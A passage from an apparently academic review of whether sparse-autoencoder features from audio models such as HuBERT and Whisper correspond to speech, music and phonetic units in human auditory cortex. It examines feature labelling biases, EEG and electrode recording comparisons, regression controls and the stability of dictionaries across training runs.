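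The frame measure, by contrast, may exclude features that detect speech sounds well. A feature counts as a speech feature only if the share of frames in which it is active is at least 4 percentage points higher for speech than for music and for other sounds. A perfect /b/ detector would probably fail, since /b/ takes up only a small part of ordinary speech. The low count of speech features therefore doesn't conflict with the many phoneme labels that Aparin and colleagues assigned.

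Two features in layer 11 of HuBERT are more specific, one firing when speech begins and the other when it ends. The first resembles the cortical responses to the start of speech that Leonard and colleagues recorded. A researcher could test this resemblance properly by varying the length of the silence before the speech and checking whether the feature also fires when music begins.

### Singing techniques and speakers' voices

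In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models More Explainable*, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 20 professional singers demonstrating ten techniques, such as vibrato and trill. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on HuBERT, WavLM, the music model MERT, and AST, a network that tags sounds. A linear probe identified the technique from the SAE features about as well as from the raw activations, even when only 5 per cent of the features were active. With raw activations, the probe's accuracy was 82 per cent for AST's last layer, 73 per cent for HuBERT's layer 3 and 60 per cent for HuBERT's layer 12.

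The probe combines many features, so these scores don't show that any one feature matches vibrato. Mariotte and colleagues also predicted standard acoustic measures of the voice, including pitch, loudness and formants. The SAE features did not improve the predictions, but each measure required fewer features, which the researchers expected because the same information has to fit into fewer active features. These measures are calculated by computer rather than judged by listeners.

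Timing is a more serious limitation here than in the MusicGen study, because Mariotte and colleagues averaged each recording's activations before training the SAE, whereas Singh and colleagues averaged features after training. A feature trained on averages cannot follow the regular rise and fall in pitch that makes up vibrato. It can detect vibrato only if the base model's average activation differs when vibrato is present.

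Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features of the speaker in five codecs. They selected 30 features for each group of speakers, changed their activations and rebuilt the speech. When they steered women's voices towards men's, a classifier's estimated probability that the speaker was female fell close to zero in every codec. Steering men's voices towards women's had a strong effect in only three. Changes in age and accent were less consistent. Randomly chosen features, which they tried in one codec, had smaller effects.

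Steering also generally made the speech harder to recognise and lowered its predicted quality, so the selected features affect more than the speaker's traits. Men's and women's voices differ on average in pitch and formants, and shifting those might be enough to change the classifier's output. In a better test of a voice category, listeners would judge the speech, and the steered recordings would be compared with ones in which only pitch and formants had changed.

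### How automatic labels bias the answer

An automatic method gave Aparin and colleagues' "ba" feature the label "a man is speaking". The method cuts out the frames in which a feature is active, joins them into two-second segments and passes these to a captioning network. A language model then summarises the captions. The captioning network was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so it had little vocabulary for phonetic detail.

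The label leads to wrong predictions, even though a man may well have been speaking in many of those frames. It implies that the feature fires when a man says "da" but not when a woman says "ba". Counting features by such labels would give too few phonetic features and too many speaker features.

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, labelled features in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that answers questions about sound. For each feature, they ranked clips by average activation multiplied by the share of the clip in which the feature was active. This raises the rank of clips in which the feature is active throughout. A feature for sudden onsets might be labelled "applause", because applause contains onsets throughout and so could rank highest.

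The three labelling methods differ in what the labelling model hears, which affects the kind of answer it is likely to give.

| Study | What the labelling model hears | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Active frames joined into two-second segments | Towards general descriptions, such as "speech" |
| Singh and colleagues | The ten clips with the highest average activation | Towards genres and instruments |
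| Faisal and colleagues | Four clips in which the feature is strong and long-lasting | Towards continuous sounds |

Instructions can add to the bias. Singh and colleagues told Gemini to find what the clips had in common and gave genres, instruments and production techniques as examples. Gemini could express low confidence, but the instructions were worded as if a shared musical pattern existed. Gemini could easily label a feature for energy near 100 Hz as "bass guitar".

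Faisal and colleagues kept the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike according to CLAP. They used CLAP again to compare the resulting names with the labels of a sound-event collection, and obtained an F1 of 0.60, against 0.08 for raw neurons. This F1 measures how well the two lists of names agree, not how accurately a feature detects a sound. Experts who listened to the top clips for 50 features rated the names 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for raw neurons. The features therefore seem much easier to name than neurons. But the experts heard only the top clips, and a name can fit those while missing most of what activates the feature, as with the "don't stop" feature that Gao and colleagues described.

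Researchers can also choose features by comparing their directions with a written description, without listening to any clips. Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026), in *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, tested this with SAEs trained on music. For 20 common tags, a classifier that used only the chosen features had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A feature whose direction is close to the word "violin" may therefore fail to fire when a violin plays. Choosing features that together reconstructed the description, while staying close to real audio, raised the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.8.

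### Categories made of several features

Guinot and colleagues also compared about 300 musical terms with every feature and found that several features usually stood out for each term. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026), some such groups of features have a clear order. Lin and Xia trained three SAEs together, one on music at its original pitch and the others on the same music shifted up by one and two semitones. All three had to activate the same-numbered features at the same moment. This encouraged feature 40 in the second SAE, for example, to represent whatever feature 40 in the first did, but a semitone higher.

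They followed these links and found rings of 12 features in the music models MuQ and MusicFM. In one ring, each feature represented a major chord (C major, C♯ major and so on), and in another, each represented a minor chord. The training encouraged links between neighbouring pitches, but it did not require the links to form a ring after 12 steps.

If all 12 major chords are equally common, a perfect C major feature has a recall of 1/12 for the category "major chord", and an F1 of about 0.15. Someone searching for single features would conclude that the model lacks the category, although the ring as a whole represents it. The same method could help identify instrument features, because a feature for an instrument should link to itself when the pitch changes.

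### Speech and music in the auditory cortex

The speech and music components that Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott found in auditory cortex are a better standard than instrument names, because they come from brain responses. The AudioSAE speech features fire more often for speech, but that is a much weaker property than the selectivity of the cortical speech component, which held up in tests with foreign and shuffled speech. Nobody seems to have tried either test on SAE features. Singh and colleagues' dictionaries cannot show whether any feature matches the music component, because the study used only music and its filter would have removed any feature that responded to all of it.

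Whole layers of audio models do predict these components. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports that networks outperformed a simpler acoustic model by the widest margin on the pitch, speech and music components. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models and found that recent models trained on a mixture of speech, music and everyday sounds best predicted the speech and music components. Models trained only on speech or only on music did worse, even on the component that matched their training. This suggests that HuBERT, trained only on speech, is a poor place to look for single features that match.

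The cortical standard is still developing. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) used recordings from inside the skull and again found separate neural populations for speech and music, as well as one that responds to singing but not to instrumental music or speech. However, *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* reports that patients listening to a story and to instrumental music used mostly shared neural resources, with no whole region selective for either. A feature that responds to both speech and music may therefore still resemble the cortex.

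A test could start by averaging each feature's activation over each of the 165 two-second sounds that Norman-Haignere and colleagues used, then correlating those averages with the music component's responses to the same sounds. With 6,144 features, the best correlation by chance would be about 0.3. Even a much higher correlation would not be enough to identify a music feature, because any feature that prefers sustained harmonic sounds will correlate with the music component to some degree. A music feature should also match the music component better than it matches the pitch component.

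The next step would be to test the features on sounds that separate the category from its acoustics. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* does this for the brain. It measured the six components' responses to natural sounds and to synthetic sounds that share many of their acoustic statistics, so the data for a direct comparison exist. If a speech feature responded equally to a sentence and its synthetic match, it would be detecting acoustic statistics, not speech. Foreign speech, shuffled speech and singing would provide further checks.

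The researcher should also test sums of features, because the speech component may itself be the sum of many narrower responses to plosives, vowels and other speech sounds. A dictionary might reproduce it the same way, without a general speech feature. To avoid an unrestricted regression, the researcher would have to choose the features in advance, for example all those with a phoneme label, and add them with equal weights.

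## Do the features track activity in the listening brain?

A feature can closely match a phoneme or an instrument without resembling any activity in a listener's brain. Only one published experiment appears to have compared SAE features from audio models directly with human brain activity. Aparin and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and found a few features in HuBERT and Whisper whose activations were related to listeners' EEG. They describe the result as "indicating alignment with human neural processing".

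### The EEG experiment

The recordings came from a 2018 study by Broderick and colleagues, in which 19 people listened to an audiobook. Aparin and colleagues used five excerpts of three minutes each, or 15 minutes per listener, and a single electrode called Pz, on the midline towards the back of the head. They ran the same excerpts through the two models and took the feature activations from the last layer. They then modelled the EEG as a delayed response to each feature:

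$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the EEG at time $t$, $s(t-\tau)$ is the feature's activation $\tau$ earlier, and $\varepsilon(t)$ is the part of the EEG that the feature does not explain. The weights $w(\tau)$, one for each lag $\tau$, make up the temporal response function (TRF). An STRF has the same form but uses a separate set of weights for each frequency band.

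Suppose a vowel feature has a weight of −0.5 at 100 milliseconds, +0.5 at 200 milliseconds and zero elsewhere. When the feature fires once with a strength of 1, the predicted EEG dips after 100 milliseconds and rises after 200. If the feature fires again 100 milliseconds later with the same strength, the second dip coincides with the first rise and they cancel. Responses to continuous speech constantly overlap, so researchers estimate the weights by regression instead of averaging the EEG after each vowel.

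Aparin and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 features from each model among those active at least once per second on average. They filtered the EEG to 1–8 Hz. They used six minutes of the recordings to find the lags at which each feature's TRF was lowest and highest. They then fitted new TRFs to the other nine minutes and tested whether the weight was reliably negative at the first lag and positive at the second. Choosing the lags on separate data was a good precaution against chance matches.

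About 1 per cent of the Whisper features (roughly 10) and 1.5 per cent of the HuBERT features (roughly 15) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Some had only negative effects, some only positive, and some both, at lags between 0 and 500 milliseconds. Many fired mostly on particular vowels, though not every time those vowels occurred.

### What the pass rate means

The correction was strict. If it covered both tests for all 1,000 features of a model, the strongest result needed a p-value below 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. Assuming the tests compared the 19 listeners, a feature's average weight had to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation across listeners to reach that threshold. Many weaker relationships would fail, so the low pass rates do not show that the other features are unrelated to the EEG. The gap of about five features between HuBERT and Whisper could easily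 be due to chance.

The features that passed are therefore unlikely to be flukes of a few listeners. But all 19 people heard the same nine minutes of speech, so the test is weaker evidence that the effects would recur with a different audiobook.

It is also unclear whether 1.5 per cent is a lot, because Aparin and colleagues did not run the test on HuBERT's raw dimensions or on a random dictionary. If random directions in HuBERT's activations passed equally often, the result would reflect HuBERT rather than the dictionary. They also did not report how many of the 1,000 features they tested were vowel features. Vowels are common and fairly long, so features for them were more likely to be active often enough to enter the test. If half of the tested features were vowel features, we would expect about half of the successful ones to be vowel features too.

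The Pz electrode also may not be a good place to look for responses to vowels. Aparin and colleagues chose it because it was one of the most informative electrodes in the 2018 study, but that study examined how the EEG changes when a word differs in meaning from the words before it. Even the best scalp electrode picks up activity from a large area of cortex, so it could not show that a feature matches a single auditory unit.

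### Loudness as an alternative explanation

Speech gets louder and softer with each syllable, and this loudness contour, called the envelope, itself affects the EEG. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) fitted TRFs to the envelope alone and found a negative response at about 100 milliseconds and a positive one at about 200. Word onsets also produced a positive response at about 200 milliseconds. These lags are all within the range Aparin and colleagues report.

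Vowels are usually louder than the consonants around them, so a vowel feature will rise and fall with the envelope to some extent. Suppose the EEG responds only to the envelope $e$, at a single lag:

$$r(t) = b\, e(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Suppose also that a feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with the envelope, and that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A regression of the EEG on the feature alone, at the same lag, then gives the feature a weight of

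$$w = \rho\, b$$

With a $\rho$ of 0.4, the feature gets 40 per cent of the envelope's weight, although the brain in this example does not respond to the vowel itself. The feature's weight drops to zero if the regression also includes the envelope, but Aparin and colleagues did not include it.

Their 1 to 8 Hz filter makes the problem worse. That range includes the usual syllable rate of around four or five per second. One cycle at 8 Hz lasts 125 milliseconds, longer than many speech sounds, so the filtered EEG can barely separate a response to a vowel from a response to the whole syllable. However, the envelope responses in *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* were significant at electrodes over the front and centre of the head, and may be weaker at Pz. This does not rule out loudness, because voltages spread widely across the scalp.

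*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares two regressions. The first uses only a mel spectrogram, loudness and word rate, and the second adds predictors from a language model. Only the improvement from the first to the second counts as evidence for the language model. The same control would help in the EEG experiment, by isolating what a vowel feature predicts beyond loudness and the spectrum.

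### Effects with no delay

Some of the EEG effects occurred at a lag of almost zero, although sound takes time to reach the cortex and produce a response there. Aparin and colleagues point out that HuBERT and Whisper use sound from both before and after each moment, so a feature might fire only at the end of a word or speech sound. The measured lag depends on both delays:

$$\text{measured lag} = \text{brain's delay} - \text{feature's delay}$$

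If the cortex and the feature both respond 100 milliseconds after a vowel begins, the measured lag between them is zero.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the other lags hard to interpret. A feature that fired 60 milliseconds before the vowel would give the same brain response a lag of 160 milliseconds. Choi and colleagues found information about upcoming sounds in HuBERT and similar models, so such features may well exist. A lag of 160 milliseconds rather than 100 is therefore not evidence that a feature corresponds to a later stage of the brain's processing.

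A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by giving the model only the sound the listener has already heard. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) did this with whole layers in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. They cut the recording into overlapping windows, each ending at the moment of interest, and used only the model's last vector for each window.

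### Predicting brain activity from whole layers

Researchers have studied whole layers far more than single features. Pepino and colleagues compared their 36 audio models with two fMRI datasets, from 8 and 20 listeners who all heard the same 165 everyday sounds. They predicted each voxel's response from each model's best layer using ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting.

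Models that did better on six audio tasks, such as recognising spoken commands and music genres, also predicted the voxels better. The correlation between task score and prediction was about 0.9 in both datasets, and about 0.7 without a few models that did very badly. Pepino and colleagues also followed the model EnCodecMAE as it learned to fill in hidden parts of sounds. Its representations became more similar to the brain's during training, especially early on, although the training used no brain data. This suggests that learning to handle ordinary sounds is enough to give a model much of the information found in auditory cortex.

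Shimizu and colleagues investigated what that information is. They used recordings from 1,268 electrodes in or on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. They predicted the activity at each electrode from layers of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, and also from six interpretable descriptions of the speech: mel spectrogram, spectrotemporal modulation, whether anyone was speaking, phonemes, grammar, and word meaning.

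To find how much a model and the descriptions had in common, they compared the variance explained by each alone with the variance explained by both together:

$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{\text{model}} + R^2_{\text{descriptions}} - R^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose a Whisper layer explains 10 per cent of the variance at an electrode, the descriptions explain 9 per cent, and both together explain 11 per cent. The shared part is then 8 per cent, which is four-fifths of what Whisper explains.

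In the real data, the descriptions accounted for over 95 per cent of the brain activity that the earliest layers explained, and over 75 per cent of what the last layers explained. The remainder was larger in larger models. Aparin and colleagues took their features from the last layers of much smaller models, so familiar properties of speech probably account for most of the link between those layers and the brain.

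Shimizu and colleagues also found that later layers gain some kinds of information and lose others. HuBERT's earliest layer captured 90 per cent of the variance in brain activity that the mel spectrogram could explain, but this share fell as low as 61 per cent in later layers. For phonemes, the share reached about 95 per cent in the middle to late layers of all three models. We can learn little from these figures about responses to individual phonemes, because the researchers sampled the brain activity only four times per second and used a count of the phonemes in the preceding half second.

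No single layer of Whisper contained all the information useful for predicting brain activity. When Shimizu and colleagues added the six descriptions to the best layer, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.073 to 0.085. These averages are low partly because most of the electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus reached correlations of about 0.7.

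Two other studies found a relationship between a model's layers and the order of processing in the brain. Fadelli (2026), in *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages*, describes work by Menoua Keshishian, Nima Mesgarani and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recorded from electrodes in the auditory cortex of 15 patients while they listened to 30 minutes of stories, and compared the recordings with each layer of a speech recogniser. The recogniser was a recurrent network that processed speech as it arrived, so it could not use sound that the patients had not yet heard. Deeper layers corresponded to areas further from primary auditory cortex, and both systems progressed from acoustic to phonetic information, then to words and meaning. The correspondence appeared only in networks trained on a specific language.

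Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, used the same podcast ECoG recordings as Shimizu and colleagues. Overall, the middle layers of a small Whisper model predicted the recordings best. Early layers did best before and around the start of each word, and middle layers did best afterwards. The predictions came from a recurrent network trained on top of Whisper. This network predicted the recordings better than a linear regression on the same layer, but it makes it harder to know how much of the correspondence was already present in Whisper.

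### Shared information without shared units

These studies give good evidence that audio models and the cortex contain much of the same information, but they cannot show whether the two divide it into the same units. This is because a regression can recover units that the features mix together, as in the example of the two frequency channels. With ridge regression, rotating all the activations does not change the predictions.

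Before running the regression, Shimizu and colleagues replaced each model's original units with principal components of their activations to reduce the number of predictors. This was sensible for their purpose, but the results would have been much the same whatever the models' individual units were.

Pepino and colleagues also note that regression can pick out the part of a representation that is relevant to the brain and ignore the rest, while RSA has to use the whole representation. With RSA, the newer models had a smaller advantage over older ones. The correlation between task score and brain similarity was also only about 0.4 to 0.5 when the weakest models were left out. A model can therefore predict brain activity well even when much of what it represents has no counterpart in the brain.

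*Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* simulates auditory fMRI experiments on several kinds of speech model and checks whether each model shows the response patterns known from human auditory cortex. This avoids crediting a model just because some weighted mix of its responses happens to fit. The same simulations would work for a single feature, since they need only its responses to each set of sounds.

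### Can features written by hand do as well?

If the link between Whisper and the brain depends mostly on familiar properties of sound, it should be possible to predict brain recordings nearly as well without a trained network. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, using brain activity and room sound recorded over seven days for a patient with 166 electrodes.

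An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote code to calculate features from the waveform. It was not allowed to train anything, so every feature had an explicit formula. After each attempt, a fixed program fitted a ridge regression to about 16 hours of recordings and gave the agent the average correlation on 44 minutes of podcast listening. The agent then revised its code and repeated this 902 times. It started with a simple imitation of the cochlea's filters and gradually added features such as modulation filters and averages over the previous few seconds.

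The final version had 3,852 features. On ten hours of recordings that the agent had never used, their average correlation with the brain activity was 0.065, compared with 0.070 for Whisper. The written features did better than Whisper at 77 of the 166 electrodes.

| Share of the variance explained by the two together | |
|---|---|
| Explained by both | 69% |
| Explained only by Whisper | 25% |
| Explained only by the written features | 6% |

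How close the written features came to Whisper depends on the measure. Their average correlation was 93 per cent of Whisper's. They explained about 80 per cent as much variance as Whisper did, accounting for 75 per cent of the variance that the two explained together, compared with Whisper's 94 per cent. The agent also had the advantage of tailoring its features to this patient over hundreds of attempts. Whisper did better than the agent's features in all five further patients. But the agent's features did better in all six patients than a set of standard acoustic features, such as spectrograms, pitch and loudness.

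Most of Whisper's success at predicting cortical activity therefore does not require anything that only a trained network could discover. If SAE features from Whisper predicted the same recordings equally well, that would be weak evidence that training had found the units the brain uses. The 25 per cent that only Whisper explains is more interesting, because a feature that accounted for some of it would be responding to something in the sound that the agent's formulas missed.

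Having a known formula doesn't make a feature an auditory unit either. Mehta and colleagues sorted their features into families and found that 87 per cent of the explained variance could not be assigned to any one family, because the families overlap so much. Spectral flatness, which measures how noise-like a sound is, reached 29 per cent of the full model's score on its own. Dividing credit among thousands of SAE features will be no easier than dividing it among these features with known formulas.

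### Better-controlled tests with language models

Researchers have compared SAE features from language models with brain activity more carefully. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. They kept only voxels that responded consistently across the repetitions, which removed much of the noise before the comparison.

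They then predicted each voxel in two steps. First, they used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to zero. It selected an average of 18 features per voxel from a dictionary of about 32,000. They then fitted new weights to the selected features and tested the predictions on other sentences. Rotating the features changes the results of the lasso but not those of ridge regression, because the lasso works best when a few individual features are enough. The selected features therefore give some evidence about the dictionary's own axes.

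The second step always included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words in a sentence are. Surprisal is related to how hard a sentence is to process, and serves as a control here, as the envelope would in the EEG experiment. In voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted the activity as well as surprisal and SAE features together. In voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content, adding the SAE features improved the predictions significantly. Without surprisal in the regression, Lepori and colleagues could easily have interpreted a link between SAE features and activity in the first group of voxels as evidence of matching content.

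The SAE features predicted brain activity better than features from mismatched sentences did, and about as well as the language model's raw activations. So the dictionary made the predictions easier to understand, but no more accurate. If its features were much closer to the brain's own units than the raw activations are, one might expect more accurate predictions, particularly from so few features.

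Another test checked whether features selected for one voxel could predict others. The features kept their original signs, so a feature that predicted higher activity in the first voxel could not predict lower activity in the second. Features selected in one language region predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as they predicted voxels in the same region (0.50 against 0.51). When features were transferred between people, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.49. A similar test for audio could show whether a vowel feature is useful for many electrodes and listeners or fits one of them by chance.

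Even this design can select features that track an unwanted property. Two of the most frequently selected features tracked how many tokens, or pieces of text, the language model split each sentence into. All the sentences had the same number of words, and rare words tend to split into more tokens, so these features probably reflected word frequency. The researchers noticed this because they examined what activated each feature instead of relying on the prediction score.

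*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* adds two controls missing from the EEG experiment. It compares features related to meaning with random sets of the same size, and with random sets whose activations vary by the same total amount. The second control matters because features with large, frequent activations are more likely to predict almost anything.

The study also tested predictions made before anyone looked at the SAE results. These were based on three earlier research programmes on meaning in the brain, and covered where five kinds of content, such as emotion and places, should be represented. The observed pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted one. Phonetic features would suit the same approach, because Mesgarani and others have already described how different parts of the superior temporal gyrus respond to them.

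| | AudioSAE and EEG | Lepori and colleagues | *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | One scalp electrode | fMRI voxels | fMRI voxels |
| Simpler explanation tested | None | Surprisal | Features of individual words |
| Comparison without an SAE | None | Raw activations | Standard annotations of word meaning |
| Chance comparison | Significance tests only | Mismatched sentences | Random features, matched in number or variance |

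fMRI is too slow to follow individual speech sounds. *Back to the Feature* instead applies the lasso to SAE features and recordings from electrodes on the brain, made while patients listened to a spoken story. It finds different sets of features for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area further forward, and also for the periods before and after each word begins. Simpler analyses of the language model's activations had suggested that the regions were much alike. This is the nearest existing design to what an audio study would need, but the features still come from a language model, which processes text and has no access to the sound.

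In vision, *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) compares the activations of individual SAE features with individual fMRI voxels, using pictures that people viewed in the scanner. This is closer to a one-to-one test than a regression on several features. But a voxel contains too many neurons to count as a single unit, so the same comparison for sound would need recordings from single neurons or the components that Norman-Haignere and colleagues separated.

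### Has anyone done this with an audio dictionary?

No published study appears to have applied these controls to SAE features from an audio model. Most of the materials exist, since Aparin and colleagues have released their dictionaries and the podcast recordings are public. The regression would always include the envelope and the mel spectrogram as predictors, in place of surprisal. The researcher would compare the selected features with HuBERT's raw activations and with a random dictionary, using windows that end at the moment of interest.

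The 30-minute podcast may provide too little data. At the four samples per second that Shimizu and colleagues used, it gives 7,200 time points, hardly more than the 6,144 features in one AudioSAE dictionary. Sampling more often would not help much, because neighbouring samples are so similar. The lasso is also unstable when features carry overlapping information, as many features for the same vowel do. It may select one of them and ignore the rest, then select a different one on another part of the podcast. The 16 hours of recordings that Mehta and colleagues used for fitting would be much more suitable, and a researcher could check whether separate hours lead to the same features.

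## What would agreement or mismatch show about dictionary learning outside language?

A researcher might compare an audio dictionary with recordings from auditory cortex, looking for a HuBERT feature that behaves like a voicing-sensitive neuron. Whether they find one depends on the neuron and on HuBERT as well as on dictionary learning, so even a well-controlled comparison would not by itself show whether dictionary learning had succeeded.

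### Three conditions for a match

A feature matches an auditory unit for the right reasons only if:

- the unit is real, so hearing does involve something like it
- the base model uses the unit, and doesn't just contain information from which a regression could calculate it
- the SAE recovers what the model uses

Suppose, purely for illustration, that these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.7. They all hold with a probability of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.33. If a mismatch occurs whenever one of them fails, its probability is 0.67, and Bayes' rule gives

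$$P(\text{SAE fails} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.3}{0.67} \approx 0.45, \qquad P(\text{model does not use the unit} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.5}{0.67} \approx 0.75$$

The mismatch raises the probability that the SAE has failed from 0.30 to 0.45, but the base model is still the more likely cause. If earlier experiments had shown that the model uses the unit, the same mismatch would raise the probability of an SAE failure to about 0.90. A researcher who wants to test dictionary learning should therefore first check whether the base model uses the unit.

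It is harder to show that a model uses a unit than to show that it contains information about that unit. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models that predict the effects of genetic variants, makes this distinction for networks trained on protein sequences. Up to 63 per cent of the strongest attention weights in such a network connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent expected by chance. According to the review, this doesn't prove that the network relies on the protein's structure to make its predictions.

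Phonetic features are probably the best candidates in audio. Sites in the cortex respond to them, and Choi and colleagues changed the voicing of resynthesised speech by moving WavLM's activations along one direction. But a separately trained vocoder produced the sound, so the experiment doesn't show that WavLM's own predictions depend on that direction. A better test would be to make the same change inside a speech recogniser and check whether its transcripts change, which would not require an SAE.

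Agreement can mislead too, because a feature may match a unit even when one of the conditions fails. If this happens with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{all three hold} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.33}{0.33 + 0.67q}$$

This is about 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5, and 0.91 when $q$ is 0.05. Misleading matches can come from the statistics of sound. Smith and Lewicki, for example, obtained ear-like filters from speech without any network. They can also come from the input format, such as Whisper's mel bands, or from searching thousands of features until one fits. Controlling for these explanations reduces $q$.

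| Result | Most likely reading | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A feature matches, and none of the controls does | Training produced the unit and the SAE recovered it | Whether the model uses the feature |
| An SAE on an untrained model matches equally well | The unit comes from the sounds, the input or the architecture | Whether the trained model also uses it |
| A mel band matches equally well | The input format supplied the unit | Whether a model trained on waveforms would learn it |
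| A random dictionary matches equally well | The search found a match that did not require learned features | Whether a stricter test would separate the dictionaries |
| No feature matches, but the base model demonstrably uses the unit | The SAE missed it or divided it among several features | Whether another size or sparsity would help |
| No feature matches, and a probe cannot find the unit in the base model | The base model lacks it | How good the SAE is |
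| No feature matches, and the unit itself is disputed | Very little | All three conditions |

### Do the same features recur?

A feature that appears in one training run but not the next is a poor candidate for a natural unit, whatever it matches. Aparin and colleagues measured how similar two features $a$ and $b$ are by comparing when they are active:

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of items on which both are active}}{\text{number of items on which at least one is active}}$$

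A feature recurs if its $\chi$ with some feature in the other dictionary exceeds a threshold. For each HuBERT layer, the table gives the share of the layer's 6,144 features that recur.

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a second SAE trained on the same layer | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| In the SAE for the next layer in this table | 1.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 24% | – |
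| In Whisper's SAE | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The low recurrence near the input, where acoustic units seem most likely to occur, may be partly due to the test recordings, which were audiobooks. The SAEs were also trained on music and other sounds, and a feature that responds only to guitars cannot recur in recordings without guitars.

The measure is also harsh on features that divide up a continuous range. Suppose two dictionaries cover the frequency range with bands of equal width, but the bands in the second dictionary start half a width higher. For tones spread evenly over the range, each band shares half its width with its nearest counterpart, so

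$$\chi = \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 0.33$$

With a threshold of 0.5, no feature would recur, even though both dictionaries represent frequency with the same resolution. A fairer test for frequency channels would therefore check whether bandwidth varies with centre frequency in the same way in both dictionaries, even if the individual bands don't recur.

Fewer than 3 per cent of HuBERT's features recur in Whisper, which Aparin and colleagues attribute to differences in training data and objectives. Both models could still have learned the units of hearing, because the two share 180 features in layer 12 and there are fewer than 100 units: about 37 frequency channels laid edge to edge, 40 phonemes and 17 phonetic properties.

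Aparin and colleagues do not describe the shared features, though anyone could examine them in the released dictionaries. Some may be trivial, because any two features that are active nearly all the time have a high $\chi$. The count may also miss features that differ only in timing. If a HuBERT feature is active for three frames and its Whisper counterpart starts one frame later, they share two frames out of four, and $\chi$ is only 0.5.

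The dictionaries for Whisper's early layers also contain many near-duplicate features. In layer 1, 793 features (13 per cent) closely resemble another feature in the same dictionary, compared with 27 in HuBERT. Anyone counting the Whisper features that match auditory units would have to remove these near-duplicates first.

### A defence of unstable features

In their theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues explain how dictionaries can differ even if networks do have a fixed set of elementary features. A dictionary too small to hold all of these atoms should recover the most common ones. More precisely, a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

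$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom is active, $C$ is a constant, and the sum covers all atoms less common than the $m$ most common. Dictionaries trained on different data should then share the atoms that are common in both datasets. In two text-embedding models, between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across training collections, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

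If this theory holds for audio, frequency channels and voicing should be among the first atoms recovered, because they are active so often. The 7 per cent recurrence in HuBERT's first layer is therefore some evidence against stable acoustic atoms there. However, the theory assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few atoms, which may not be true of early audio layers.

Peng and colleagues also give a reason not to draw conclusions from a single dictionary size. In one of their models, a feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because narrower features for "ab" or "ap" activated on some of those words instead. Its accuracy recovered in the largest dictionaries, and the decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had more active features. A general voicing feature might likewise be missing from a dictionary of 6,144 features with 50 active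 at a time, but present in one with different settings.

### Good scores from the wrong features

Even a stable dictionary could consist of the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this using artificial activations with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and combined about 20 of them to make each activation vector. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features per vector.

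When all the true features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The SAE with the batch rule recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance. Top-k recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three each recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

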